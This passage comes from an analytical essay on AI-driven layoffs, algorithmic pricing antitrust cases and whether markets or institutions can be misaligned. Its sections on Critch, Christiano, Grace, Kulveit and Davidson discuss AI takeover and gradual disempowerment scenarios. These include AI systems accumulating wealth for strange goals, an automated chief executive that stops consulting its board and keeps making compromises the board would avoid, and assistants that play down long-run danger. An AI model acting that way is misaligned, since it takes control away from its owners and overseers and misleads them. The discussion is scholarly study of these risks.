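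The ruling leaves the harder cases open. The guests didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said such sharing might have changed its analysis. The court also didn't decide what happens when a firm hands its pricing over to a vendor whose decisions are binding. Those two features would bring shared software closest to being a single agent that acts for the whole market.

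US antitrust agencies take a broader view of agreement. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), they argued that a vendor can invite competitors to act collectively and that the competitors can accept by signing up, without agreeing directly with each other. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the full appeals court to reconsider the *Gibson* ruling, arguing that it would exempt a growing practice from scrutiny. The ruling stood, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The ruling still binds federal courts in nine western states, but the Supreme Court's refusal doesn't mean it agrees with the ruling.

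The case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents, involved the data sharing that was missing in *Gibson*. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 and early 2023. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the apartment renters' claims proceed. The judge was most persuaded by the allegation that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that competitors had to do the same, and that RealPage would use all the data to recommend rents. That knowledge helped connect the landlords to each other and to RealPage.

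No trial has tested the renters' allegations. The court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). RealPage had already settled with the Justice Department on terms that stop its software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents.

Government cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argue they can still sue RealPage despite the federal settlement. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but can't claim damages again on behalf of residents. The District is also suing in its local court, but a judge has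 cancelled the jury trial set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### Laws aimed at the software

Legislatures can act without waiting for courts to find that firms had an agreement. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* describes new state and local laws on pricing software as well as the defendants' court victories. Two state laws passed in 2025 take different approaches.

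California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, so plaintiffs who rely on that rule still have to prove a conspiracy. But the law makes such cases easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends, even without a conspiracy.

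New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It covers software that collects information about rents or leases from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends what to charge. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly use such software to set rents count as having agreed not to compete, even if they have never communicated with each other.

New York law still takes each landlord's state of mind into account, but it doesn't require proof of a shared one. A legislature could write a similar rule for staffing software that pooled private data from rival employers and recommended layoffs. That rule would not apply to the ten firms if each had bought its own customer-service program and decided alone how many clerks to dismiss.

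## The view that the competitive process itself has a purpose

The ten firms automate far more than would maximise their joint profit, but they come very close to minimising their costs. In the milder version of the layoff model, AI does a task for 0.3 of a wage, plus an integration cost that rises as firms move on to harder tasks. The average task is cheapest, at 0.755 of a wage, when firms automate 70% of the work. Competing firms automate 66.5%, which brings the average cost to 0.756. Their joint profit would be highest at 35%, where the average task costs 0.816. With more firms in the sector, the competitive rate would be even closer to 70%.

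An outsider who saw only these figures might conclude that the sector was trying to produce as cheaply as possible. Low cost is the sector's *as-if goal*, meaning what it behaves as though it were pursuing. Some writers go further and treat such a goal as the system's real purpose.

### Stafford Beer's maxim

The British management consultant Stafford Beer wrote in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and organisations. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

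One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that other things went wrong with his car before the garage could fix the first fault. To the company, this may have been a system for keeping little money tied up in parts, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying them. He accepted that observers assign purposes to systems, which makes it hard to use his maxim to find the one true purpose of a market. An owner might see the ten-firm market as a system for cutting costs, while a dismissed clerk might see it as one for getting rid of clerks.

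The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025, and his readers defended it with about half a dozen interpretations. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title uses the maxim's initials, Alexander says the most popular interpretation is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people don't change it, we should consider whether it has a more important hidden purpose that it does achieve. He agrees that this is worth considering.

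This interpretation is the easiest to defend if it is taken only as a reason to investigate. If competition through AI kept reducing wages and sales, and governments left the rules alone, a sensible step would be to check whether the companies that sell AI had lobbied against changing them. But legislators may also do nothing because they can't agree on a remedy.

### How competition selects firms

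An industry can look as if it is minimising costs even if none of its managers is trying to. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that managers can't choose the most profitable option if they can't foresee the results of their decisions. But only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers were thinking. Similarly, plants grow on the sunny side of a building because leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster, not because the plants want to be there.

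In Alchian's main example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Cars on the other roads soon run out of petrol, and the drivers still moving look well informed. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would be on that road instead, although no driver had changed route.

Alchian applied this to hiring. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that the rise didn't affect how many people it employs. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to machinery still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Cheap AI could have the same effect. Imagine that half of a sector's output comes from firms that use AI for office work and half from firms that don't, and that no firm changes its methods. If the AI users grow by 10% a year and the others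 shrink by 10% a year, the AI users will produce 73% of the output after five years and 88% after ten.

Alchian believed that real managers experiment and copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting blindly. A board that buys an AI system because its most profitable rival has one is copying in this way, and it may have no forecast of its own.

Economists have used Alchian's argument to justify treating firms as profit maximisers, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the subject, opens with a passage from it. Alchian's own claim was weaker. A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual competitors. Competition also selects only among methods that somebody has tried.

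In the layoff model, lost sales fall equally on all ten firms, so they don't affect any firm's position relative to the others. In the first numerical example, a firm that automates a task ends up 0.3 of a wage ahead of a rival that doesn't, however deep the slump is. In the milder version, a firm that automated 70% of its tasks would be slightly ahead of rivals that automated 66.5%, even though its own profit would be slightly lower than if it had matched them. Selection alone would therefore bring the sector to 70%, the level that minimizes a firm's costs. Profit-seeking managers stop a little earlier because they consider the tenth of the lost sales that falls on their own firm.

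This is good evidence that competition acts as if low costs were its goal. It doesn't support the same claim about the slump, which selection neither favours nor prevents. Selection may also be weak in practice, because a firm that keeps its staff may earn less than its rivals for years without making a loss.

### Moloch and the production web

Alexander himself had written the best-known account of a harmful system that nobody wants. In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, he asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and answers that it is Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Moloch stands for a pattern of incentives. People are competing for something, and one of them gains an advantage by giving up something else that they all value. The others have to do the same to keep pace. In the end nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost something they valued.

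The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to describe such patterns without invoking a god. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is *agent-agnostic* because anyone can lead the way, and *robust* because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

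He thinks a robust process probably has a *control loop*, which is feedback that corrects departures from its course. Among companies, the control loop is competitive pressure, which shifts business from slow producers to fast ones.

Critch illustrates this with a story about a "production web". Companies buy AI tools to advise managers, then replace the managers with the tools, and any company that holds back falls behind. Heavily automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin trading mainly with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, but regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even boards can't tell whether their companies still serve humanity. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out. The story is an early and extreme version of what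 researchers now call gradual disempowerment.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original the companies abandon banks for digital currencies.

These retellings illustrate what "robust" means, but they can't show that a real economy is robust, because Critch chose how each one would end. The layoff model is a somewhat better test. If a subsidy led one of the ten firms to keep its staff, the other nine would automate just as much as before, and the tenth would automate too when the subsidy ended. A tax on all ten would change the result. Critch similarly concludes that reducing competitive pressure may succeed where correcting one company or AI system fails, though he thinks both are valuable.

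He advises against treating these processes as agents because he expects the confusion to outweigh the benefit. He also thinks some of the processes are good, such as competition among private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

### Whose goal is maximum production?

In Critch's story, the objective of each company "could loosely be described as" maximising production. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, asked how such a goal could be put into practice if none of the agents cared about it. He argued that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything and invest efficiently, but would then use the proceeds for the shareholders, who would presumably want food and water. If the shareholders starve, he said, either the AI systems have stopped serving them, which is ordinary misalignment, or some new collective agent has appeared, and Critch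 hadn't described one.

Critch replied with the case of an automated chief executive. At first it checks its decisions with the board, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without them. It then makes more and more compromises that the board would rather avoid. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never manage to agree. Christiano wasn't persuaded that such an AI counts as well aligned. He thought keeping people happy for the moment while drifting away from what they really want was a central example of misalignment.

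Christiano also doubted that competition is strong enough to eliminate owners who care about people. He roughly estimated that if investors saved 99% of their income on average and one saved only 95%, that investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew ten thousandfold. Critch answered that people who want influence will often copy or invest in whoever is most ruthless, so small advantages build up.

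Christiano's estimate is a good reason to doubt that competition must end in extinction, but it doesn't apply as well to layoffs. A firm that pays a full wage for work its rivals get done for 0.7 of that wage is at a much larger disadvantage than an investor who spends an extra 4% of income. Carl Shulman raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He argued that powerful governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and that truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger. A few governments might therefore be able to stop a process that no single company could.

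Christiano guessed that "maximising production" was only Critch's way of describing what many systems did together, and he thought the story should have presented the result as a serious bargaining failure among the machines. Critch agreed that it is a bargaining failure if everyone ends up in a system that everyone thinks is bad, and said he should have written this more often. They still disagreed about how much of the danger would remain if each AI system were well aligned with its owner.

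A bargaining failure can occur without the market having a purpose. Each of the ten firms would gain by breaking an agreement to limit automation, and antitrust law discourages them from making one. These two facts are enough to explain why the firms don't limit it. Thinking of the market as pursuing low costs may still help someone predict what the firms will do, but it doesn't identify another cause.

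### Buses, hospitals and side effects

Although he wrote about Moloch, Alexander rejects Beer's maxim. He argues that the purpose of New York's buses is to carry passengers, and that the large amount of carbon dioxide they emit is a side effect. Similarly, a cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients is trying to cure as many as it can, and it falls short because cancer is hard to cure.

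One reader replied that if the people running a system know about a side effect and decide the system is worth having anyway, the side effect is also part of its purpose. Alexander answers by imagining a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide and has huge pipes that people sometimes ride along on motorcycles. Both the department and the bus service produce emissions and transport, so we need the word "purpose" to explain how they differ.

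Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander*, defends a narrower use of the maxim that was first proposed in a comment on Alexander's original post. The hospital fails because its task is difficult, but a civil service that rewards caution is slow because of its incentives, and changing them could produce different results. Reddy thinks that what a system does is a good guide to its purpose in cases like the civil service. Alexander had answered the comment by saying that "goal" and "purpose" mean the same thing, and that it is clearer to say that the civil service aims at rapid change but bad incentives prevent it. Reddy replied that goals belong to people, whereas systems can have purposes that nobody intended, just as a bird's wings are for flying even though nobody designed them.

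AI layoffs meet Reddy's condition, because the slump comes from the firms' incentives and different rules could prevent it. But Reddy also suggests finding a system's purpose by asking what problem it solves and why it continues to exist. Cheap production solves a problem for the firms, but a slump does not. So even Reddy's version of the maxim gives little reason to call the slump the purpose of the market.

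Alexander's best argument is that a claim about purpose should lead to correct predictions. The hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70%, nobody would accept a plan to bring it back down to 66%. The same test works for the ten firms. They would buy software that did the same work for less money, but none would pay for a scheme that reduced sales across the sector and saved nothing. Treating low cost as the market's purpose predicts both decisions correctly, while treating the slump as its purpose wrongly predicts that the firms would pay for the scheme.

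Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested a test, based on double effect, of whether the system would readily switch to a method that produced the good without the bad. Alexander found this interesting but pointed out that some systems have no single answer. A charity's donors and staff might gladly stop paying its chief executive if it could help the poor just as well without one, while the chief executive would object. The test is easier to apply to the ten firms, because each would welcome a way to save on wages without losing sales.

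When a reader compared the maxim to Moloch, Alexander agreed that such situations are worth discussing but denied that "purpose" is the right word for them. He found it odd to say that two countries in a nuclear arms race form a system whose purpose is to have an arms race. He accepted, however, that the word makes sense for an undesigned system "with no humans in it". Markets contain many people with purposes of their own, so readers can easily mistake a claim about a market's purpose for an accusation against the people in it.

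Talk of a single system can also hide how a result comes about. Alexander describes San Francisco, where some groups build shelters for homeless people and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Both kinds of group do what they claim to do, and their efforts partly cancel out. Someone who concluded that "the system" exists to preserve homelessness would understand the city less well. Unlike these groups, the ten firms all want the same kind of thing, but we can still explain the result by each firm's aims and how they interact.

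### When an effect explains its own cause

An older debate among Marxist philosophers offers a more exact test of this view. A *functional explanation* explains something by its effects, as when a biologist says that birds have hollow bones because such bones make flying easier. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1978 that the central claims of Marx's theory of history are functional explanations. The social theorist Jon Elster accepted functional explanations in biology, where natural selection connects the effect to the trait, but thought that social scientists rarely had a comparable mechanism.

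*Functional Explanation*, AcaWiki's summary of a chapter by Elster, says he objects to explaining a practice by beneficial consequences that nobody intended or recognised, unless the writer can show a feedback mechanism by which those consequences keep the practice going.

Elster also complained that Marxists changed the time scale to suit their conclusion. If a government policy helped business, they said it served capitalists, and if it hurt business, they said it served capitalists in the long run. People can argue in the same way that AI layoffs serve owners even when they reduce profits, because they weaken the workers who remain. Elster objected that a process without foresight can't accept a loss now for a later gain. Alchian made a similar point with a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound because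 it would first have to climb down. So anyone who claims that a slump serves owners by giving them more power over workers later has to identify somebody who planned it.

Cohen replied that we can have good reason to accept a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin saw that animals' features suited their needs and rightly thought this was no accident. Cohen held that the evidence can be a pattern in which a practice appears whenever it would have a certain effect. If firms adopted AI wherever it would reduce costs and nowhere else, that would be evidence that they adopted it because it reduces costs.

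Elster replied that a third factor might produce the same pattern. Suppose energetic new managers are good at saving money with AI and also like to be seen using it. AI would then appear mostly in firms where it saves money, even if the savings had nothing to do with the decision to adopt it. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, thinks that Elster's demand for mechanisms is a better foundation for functional explanation than Cohen's general laws, because it shows what a successful explanation would need.

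When AI reduces a firm's costs and raises its profit, the board notices and keeps the system, rivals copy it, and firms with higher costs lose ground. Lower costs therefore help explain why cost-cutting with AI spreads. Most of this is intentional, since managers usually buy AI to save money. Only the parts that work without anyone understanding them, such as blind imitation and the failure of high-cost firms, need a functional explanation.

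The slump fails Elster's test in the basic layoff model, because a firm saves 0.3 on each task whether sales are high or low, so falling sales give it no extra reason to automate. In Banerjee and Wang's model of local service firms, the slump does help to sustain its own cause, because firms with low sales can't afford specialist teams and so stay automated. But every firm earns less than it would if they all kept their teams, so the effect doesn't benefit the firms that sustain it, and "vicious circle" describes it better than "purpose". Researchers could test whether a real industry works like this by checking whether firms automate more after losing customers for an unrelated reason, such as the closure of a nearby factory.

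## The view that institutions can be misaligned without intending anything

In Grace's story, the businessman Bob buys an AI strategist although he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, and he turns out to be right. The AI systems gather wealth and influence, and their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. They end up spending all the resources in the universe on keeping many twenty-first-century companies thriving, and the future is worthless to everyone else.

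The result looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred a good business to a long human future. He didn't want the AI's future, but he didn't mind it enough to give up the software, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when the people running them expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The result also looks like misalignment, because the AI's values won, though they won only because people like Bob bought the systems. It may also have been an accident on the part of legislators or the software's makers, who let such a large decision fall to Bob, though Bob himself made no error. Grace thinks the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the AI's strange values, and calls it "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

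Misuse, misalignment and accident, in these senses, all require somebody's bad aim or mistake. On another view, an institution can be misaligned without either, if there is a lasting gap between its results and people's interests. The economy that left the decision to Bob is misaligned in this sense, because it served him well but failed the people who came later. Similarly, a bus network that no longer goes where people live is failing its passengers, whatever its planners intend.

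### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the best-known argument that AI could misalign institutions without anyone wanting it. The paper starts with why institutions serve people. Firms have paid people because they needed workers, and have made what people wanted because households were their customers. States have depended on citizens for taxes and soldiers. Votes and laws also keep institutions responsive, but they have had force partly because institutions depended on people.

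AI could weaken institutions' dependence on people in stages. A firm that can get work done more cheaply by AI hires fewer people, and competition pushes its rivals to do the same. As wages become a smaller part of all income, household spending matters less to producers, who turn to other buyers. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent citizens who no longer fund it. AI also gives the state more influence over what people believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. These changes reinforce each other, since companies with more of the wealth can do more to shape the law. Eventually people can't make the institutions serve their needs again. Keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources, so Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't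 be enough to stop it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

This danger differs from the one in the layoff model. There, the ten firms suffer because they still need household spending, so their owners have a reason to support a limit on automation. A slump in sales would be a sign that firms still depend on ordinary people. If firms came to sell mainly to each other and to the rich, layoffs would no longer hurt them, and their owners would lose that reason to support a limit.

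States that live on oil are the nearest thing to a precedent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, compares a future state living on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia, where the government spends heavily on public jobs and subsidies but gives citizens little political say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is a strong democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people in such a state would lack political influence than that they would be poor. It also gives some support to the paper's conclusion that governments should pass a token tax early, while they still have an incentive to.

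### Living on what AI earns

People who lose their wages to AI might still own the AI systems. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats AI as labour in production, because it does work people would otherwise do, but as capital in ownership, because people can buy and accumulate it. Its earnings therefore go to its owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson uses this point against Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will be capital income and will go to humans. Even if they did, people could quickly build more of them until their wages fell to subsistence level, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to humans.

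Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, put a similar objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, likewise points out that the returns from automation will go somewhere, and that governments could share them out through tax credits or a basic income.

Davidson accepts that, by default, only a small fraction of people would own much capital. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, but doesn't expect all humans to lose it. This difference is important to whether humanity survives, but matters less to a laid-off clerk who owns hardly any shares.

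Kulveit replied that it is hard for a fund to track an economy during radical technological change, so ordinary investors could miss much of the growth. He also argued that property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely more on the state just as it came to need them less. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but workers who lose their savings can still live on their wages, so losing wages does make people more vulnerable.

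Kulveit also argued that people can keep a formal right to money without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king now has very little say over what it collects or how the government spends it. But English kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If the comparison holds, owners of capital would probably notice that they were losing control, and would resist.

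### Warnings from truthful advisers

Davidson also doubts that the people who run leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if AI were well aligned. Like Carl Shulman in the debate with Critch, he expects truthful AI assistants to warn them. There are only a few such states and companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so he thinks they could keep an agreement to hold back.

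In the layoff model, the firms automate even with perfect foresight. Advice can prevent the harm only if it reaches someone who can set a rule for everyone, or a group small enough to keep an agreement. Davidson's argument is therefore much stronger for a few governments than for thousands of employers. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user wouldn't protect them from a competitive race to the bottom.

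Kulveit expects a ministry's AI advisers to serve the ministry, and thinks that the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. In his view, AI systems loyal to a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the problem and change the systems' goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

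Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks AI that does what its developers want and approve of could disempower people, but AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection could not. Davidson is less worried than Kulveit even about AI aligned only with its developers.

### Are there steps missing?

Critics often find the scenario too abstract. Davidson asks what competition would push people to do that would harm everyone, such as stop producing food, and how strong that push would be. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

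*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out a chain of steps in which selective public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, and so can no longer challenge the AI's. But any of these steps might not follow from the one before. For example, a ministry could make its staff practise deciding cases without AI, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand.

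*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a mechanism that researchers could look for inside companies today. People who rely on an AI system can form a distorted picture of reality, or make value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of such people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, more and more of the important work will reflect values that the workers wouldn't endorse.

Davidson then tried to construct a better scenario, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty companies build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The systems spend some of their effort on worthless aims of their own, though they don't seek power. Firms that use them still gain an advantage, and many customers choose assistants that play down the long-run danger. People who object to this use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of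 the economy shrinks. The scenario has the concrete steps he had asked for, but it depends on AI that is at least slightly misaligned.

### Aligning institutions together with AI

If a well-aligned AI system can still serve a badly aligned institution, it makes sense to work on both. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning both with what people value at the same time. It uses social media to explain how those values get lost. A user wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each level responds sensibly to the number it receives, but each number reflects less of what the user wanted than the one before.

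Edelman and colleagues give two more reasons why institutions drift. Shared goals can be hard to express, as when a debate about schools becomes a debate about test scores and nobody argues for creative or well-rounded citizens. Institutions can also be corrected too slowly, because technology changes faster than laws, which take years to change.

They propose recording what people value in a more structured form than clicks, votes or slogans. In one experiment they describe, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, such as whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the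 process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for choosing an AI system's principles, but the experiment didn't test the process on people who stood to lose their jobs.

For markets, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI-powered intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of consumers at once. An intermediary might pay an AI company according to how much its users' lives improved by the users' own standards. This could help where companies misread their customers, but the ten firms already know that their clerks want to keep their wages. An intermediary acting for the firms' customers might reward the firms for quick, accurate answers and so speed up the layoffs. It would count the lost wages only if it also acted for the clerks, and then it would be doing much of what a government does. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic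 activity that harms people or has little to do with their wellbeing, which is closer to the remedy that follows from the layoff model.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing, so aligning AI means aligning the economy first. They favour limits on resource use, and would replace maximising with aiming for enough. If AI caused mass unemployment, they would use a wealth tax and a basic income, partly so that people could still afford what AI produces.

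The weakest part of the argument is its claim that developers in such an economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. A firm trains its customer-service program to answer questions, and the program can displace clerks without having growth as a goal. But the case for changing the economy doesn't depend on this claim, because the clerks lose their wages whether or not the program has that goal.

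### Are corporations already misaligned AI?

People who say that institutions can be misaligned often use companies as their example. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argues that corporations are artificial agents that already exist among us, since the state creates them and they solve problems in pursuit of their goals. He concludes that we need ways to make them behave as responsible members of society.

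AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses the comparison with corporations to challenge a common argument for AI catastrophe. According to that argument, powerful AI systems will have goals, these will almost certainly differ from ours, and the systems will therefore take control of the future. Most of the argument still seems to work if we replace "AI systems" with "corporations", but few people think corporations will destroy the world. Corporations' goals differ from ours but overlap enough that many people are glad corporations exist, and other organised groups can keep corporations more or less under control. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to explain how it differs from corporations.

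There are several plausible answers. Corporations consist of people, who would refuse to carry out a plan that killed their own families. Corporations also react slowly, so governments can often keep up with them. A company can design an aeroplane that no single engineer could, because thousands of people can share the work, but it can't combine their minds to make one brilliant decision. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. An advanced AI system might run much faster than any person and make perfect copies of itself, which no company can do with its best employee.

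All these differences assume that people do the company's work. A firm that replaces its staff with AI has fewer employees who might refuse an order, and it can act faster than a regulator. The comparison between corporations and AI may therefore become more accurate as automation spreads. It still won't apply to a whole market, so anyone who calls a market misaligned has to show, without attributing goals to it, that it serves people badly.

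### Why a bad outcome isn't enough

Nearly every institution disappoints somebody, so a careless critic could call nearly all of them misaligned. Großmann sees the same danger in judging AI systems by their results alone. In one sense, a system is misaligned when it departs from a specified target, such as its developer's intentions, even if no harm follows. In a broader sense, people call a system misaligned because it had harmful effects, including on third parties.

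Intentions are also hard to identify because nobody can observe them directly. A user's "intention" might be the literal instruction, the broader goal behind it, the result they expected, or a result they would have approved of.

An aligned system can also cause harm by accident or because of outside events, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The same is true of institutions. Incomes can collapse after an earthquake in a country with excellent institutions, and a labour market that would do nothing for displaced workers can look harmless for years because few people are losing their jobs.

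Großmann supports fixing the target in advance by analogy with negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. People should choose an institution's target beforehand, but much of the evidence about whether it was met can only come later. What a finance director could have known helps determine whether the director is to blame. But if the target is workers' incomes over the next five years, those incomes show whether the market met it, even if nobody could have predicted them.

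Choosing the standard is hard too. Großmann distinguishes three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and keeping up as the target changes. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins interact. This seemingly harmless help could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to depend on a similar interaction. AI can also change the values people use to judge it. If ten years of automation led people to care less about having a career, people surveyed at the end would report less harm than people had expected at the start.

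Some philosophers answer that a fair process could choose the principles for AI, so people wouldn't have to agree on a single set of values. Großmann replies that we would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to solve alignment once and for all, but institutions routinely manage with imperfect processes. People who disagree about whether 2% is the right inflation target can still agree on whether a central bank has missed it.

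### Target, baseline and period

A claim that an institution is misaligned is testable only if it specifies a *target*, a *baseline* and a *period*. The target defines whose interests count and how to measure them. The baseline is what we compare the results with, and the period is how long we give the institution before judging it.

The milder version of the layoff model, in which competing firms automate 66.5% of their tasks, shows how much the target and baseline matter. The table gives the change in profit or workers' income, as a fraction of a wage and averaged over all tasks:

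| Target | Compared with no AI | Compared with automating 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' profit | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Workers' income | −0.47 | −0.22 |

Profits have risen since AI arrived but could have been higher, so one can rightly say either that the market works or that it fails. Both comparisons of profits leave out workers, who are worse off than they were before AI and than they could have been.

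A market has no charter stating its purpose, so anyone who assigns it a goal has to defend that choice. Edelman and colleagues want markets to coordinate human needs and resources, a goal that is reasonable but too vague to measure.

An organisation may also work towards a different target from the one it announces. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) suggest ways to find out which kind of institution shapes a company's decisions about AI. One is to count telling phrases in its documents. Frequent use of "return on investment", for instance, suggests a corporate way of thinking, while "fairness metrics" suggests a professional one. They also recommend interviews and observation, which are probably better evidence because public documents may mainly show how a company wants to look.

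The target also matters to the dispute about gradual disempowerment. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement. A government that did this and made its citizens healthier and richer would serve their interests, but they might no longer control it.

Choosing a suitable baseline helps to distinguish a misaligned institution from one with a difficult task. Alexander's cancer hospital looks bad compared with a perfect hospital, but not compared with real ones if none of them does better with similar patients. A useful baseline for a market is what it would produce under a rule that a government could realistically adopt.

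The result of a test also depends on the period it covers. If displaced workers need five years to get back to their old pay, a test after one year would find a large gap and a test after ten years would find none, though the workers would still have lost a great deal in between. Claims about permanent loss are harder to test, because nobody can observe permanence within a fixed period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both effective influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so a temporary loss of control doesn't count. Researchers can still check whether people are able to take back decisions they have delegated.

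A researcher could test the claim that, over five years, clerks in the ten firms' region will lose more income than similar clerks in a region where a tax has slowed automation. The test would require wage records from both regions and a good reason to think the regions would otherwise have developed alike, but it would not require evidence of what any of the firms intended.

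## How to test whether a group of agents has a goal of its own

Wage records could show that a market leaves clerks worse off than a feasible rule would, but not that the market was pursuing a goal. Anyone who thinks it was needs a way to test that. Most attempts at a test start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may treat a thing as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

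The *intentional stance* is Dennett's term for interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). The alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone could claim that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. The intentional stance works better for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because its network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short and useful description. A thermostat is a borderline case because "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it wants to keep the room warm" are equally simple.

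### Any behaviour maximises something

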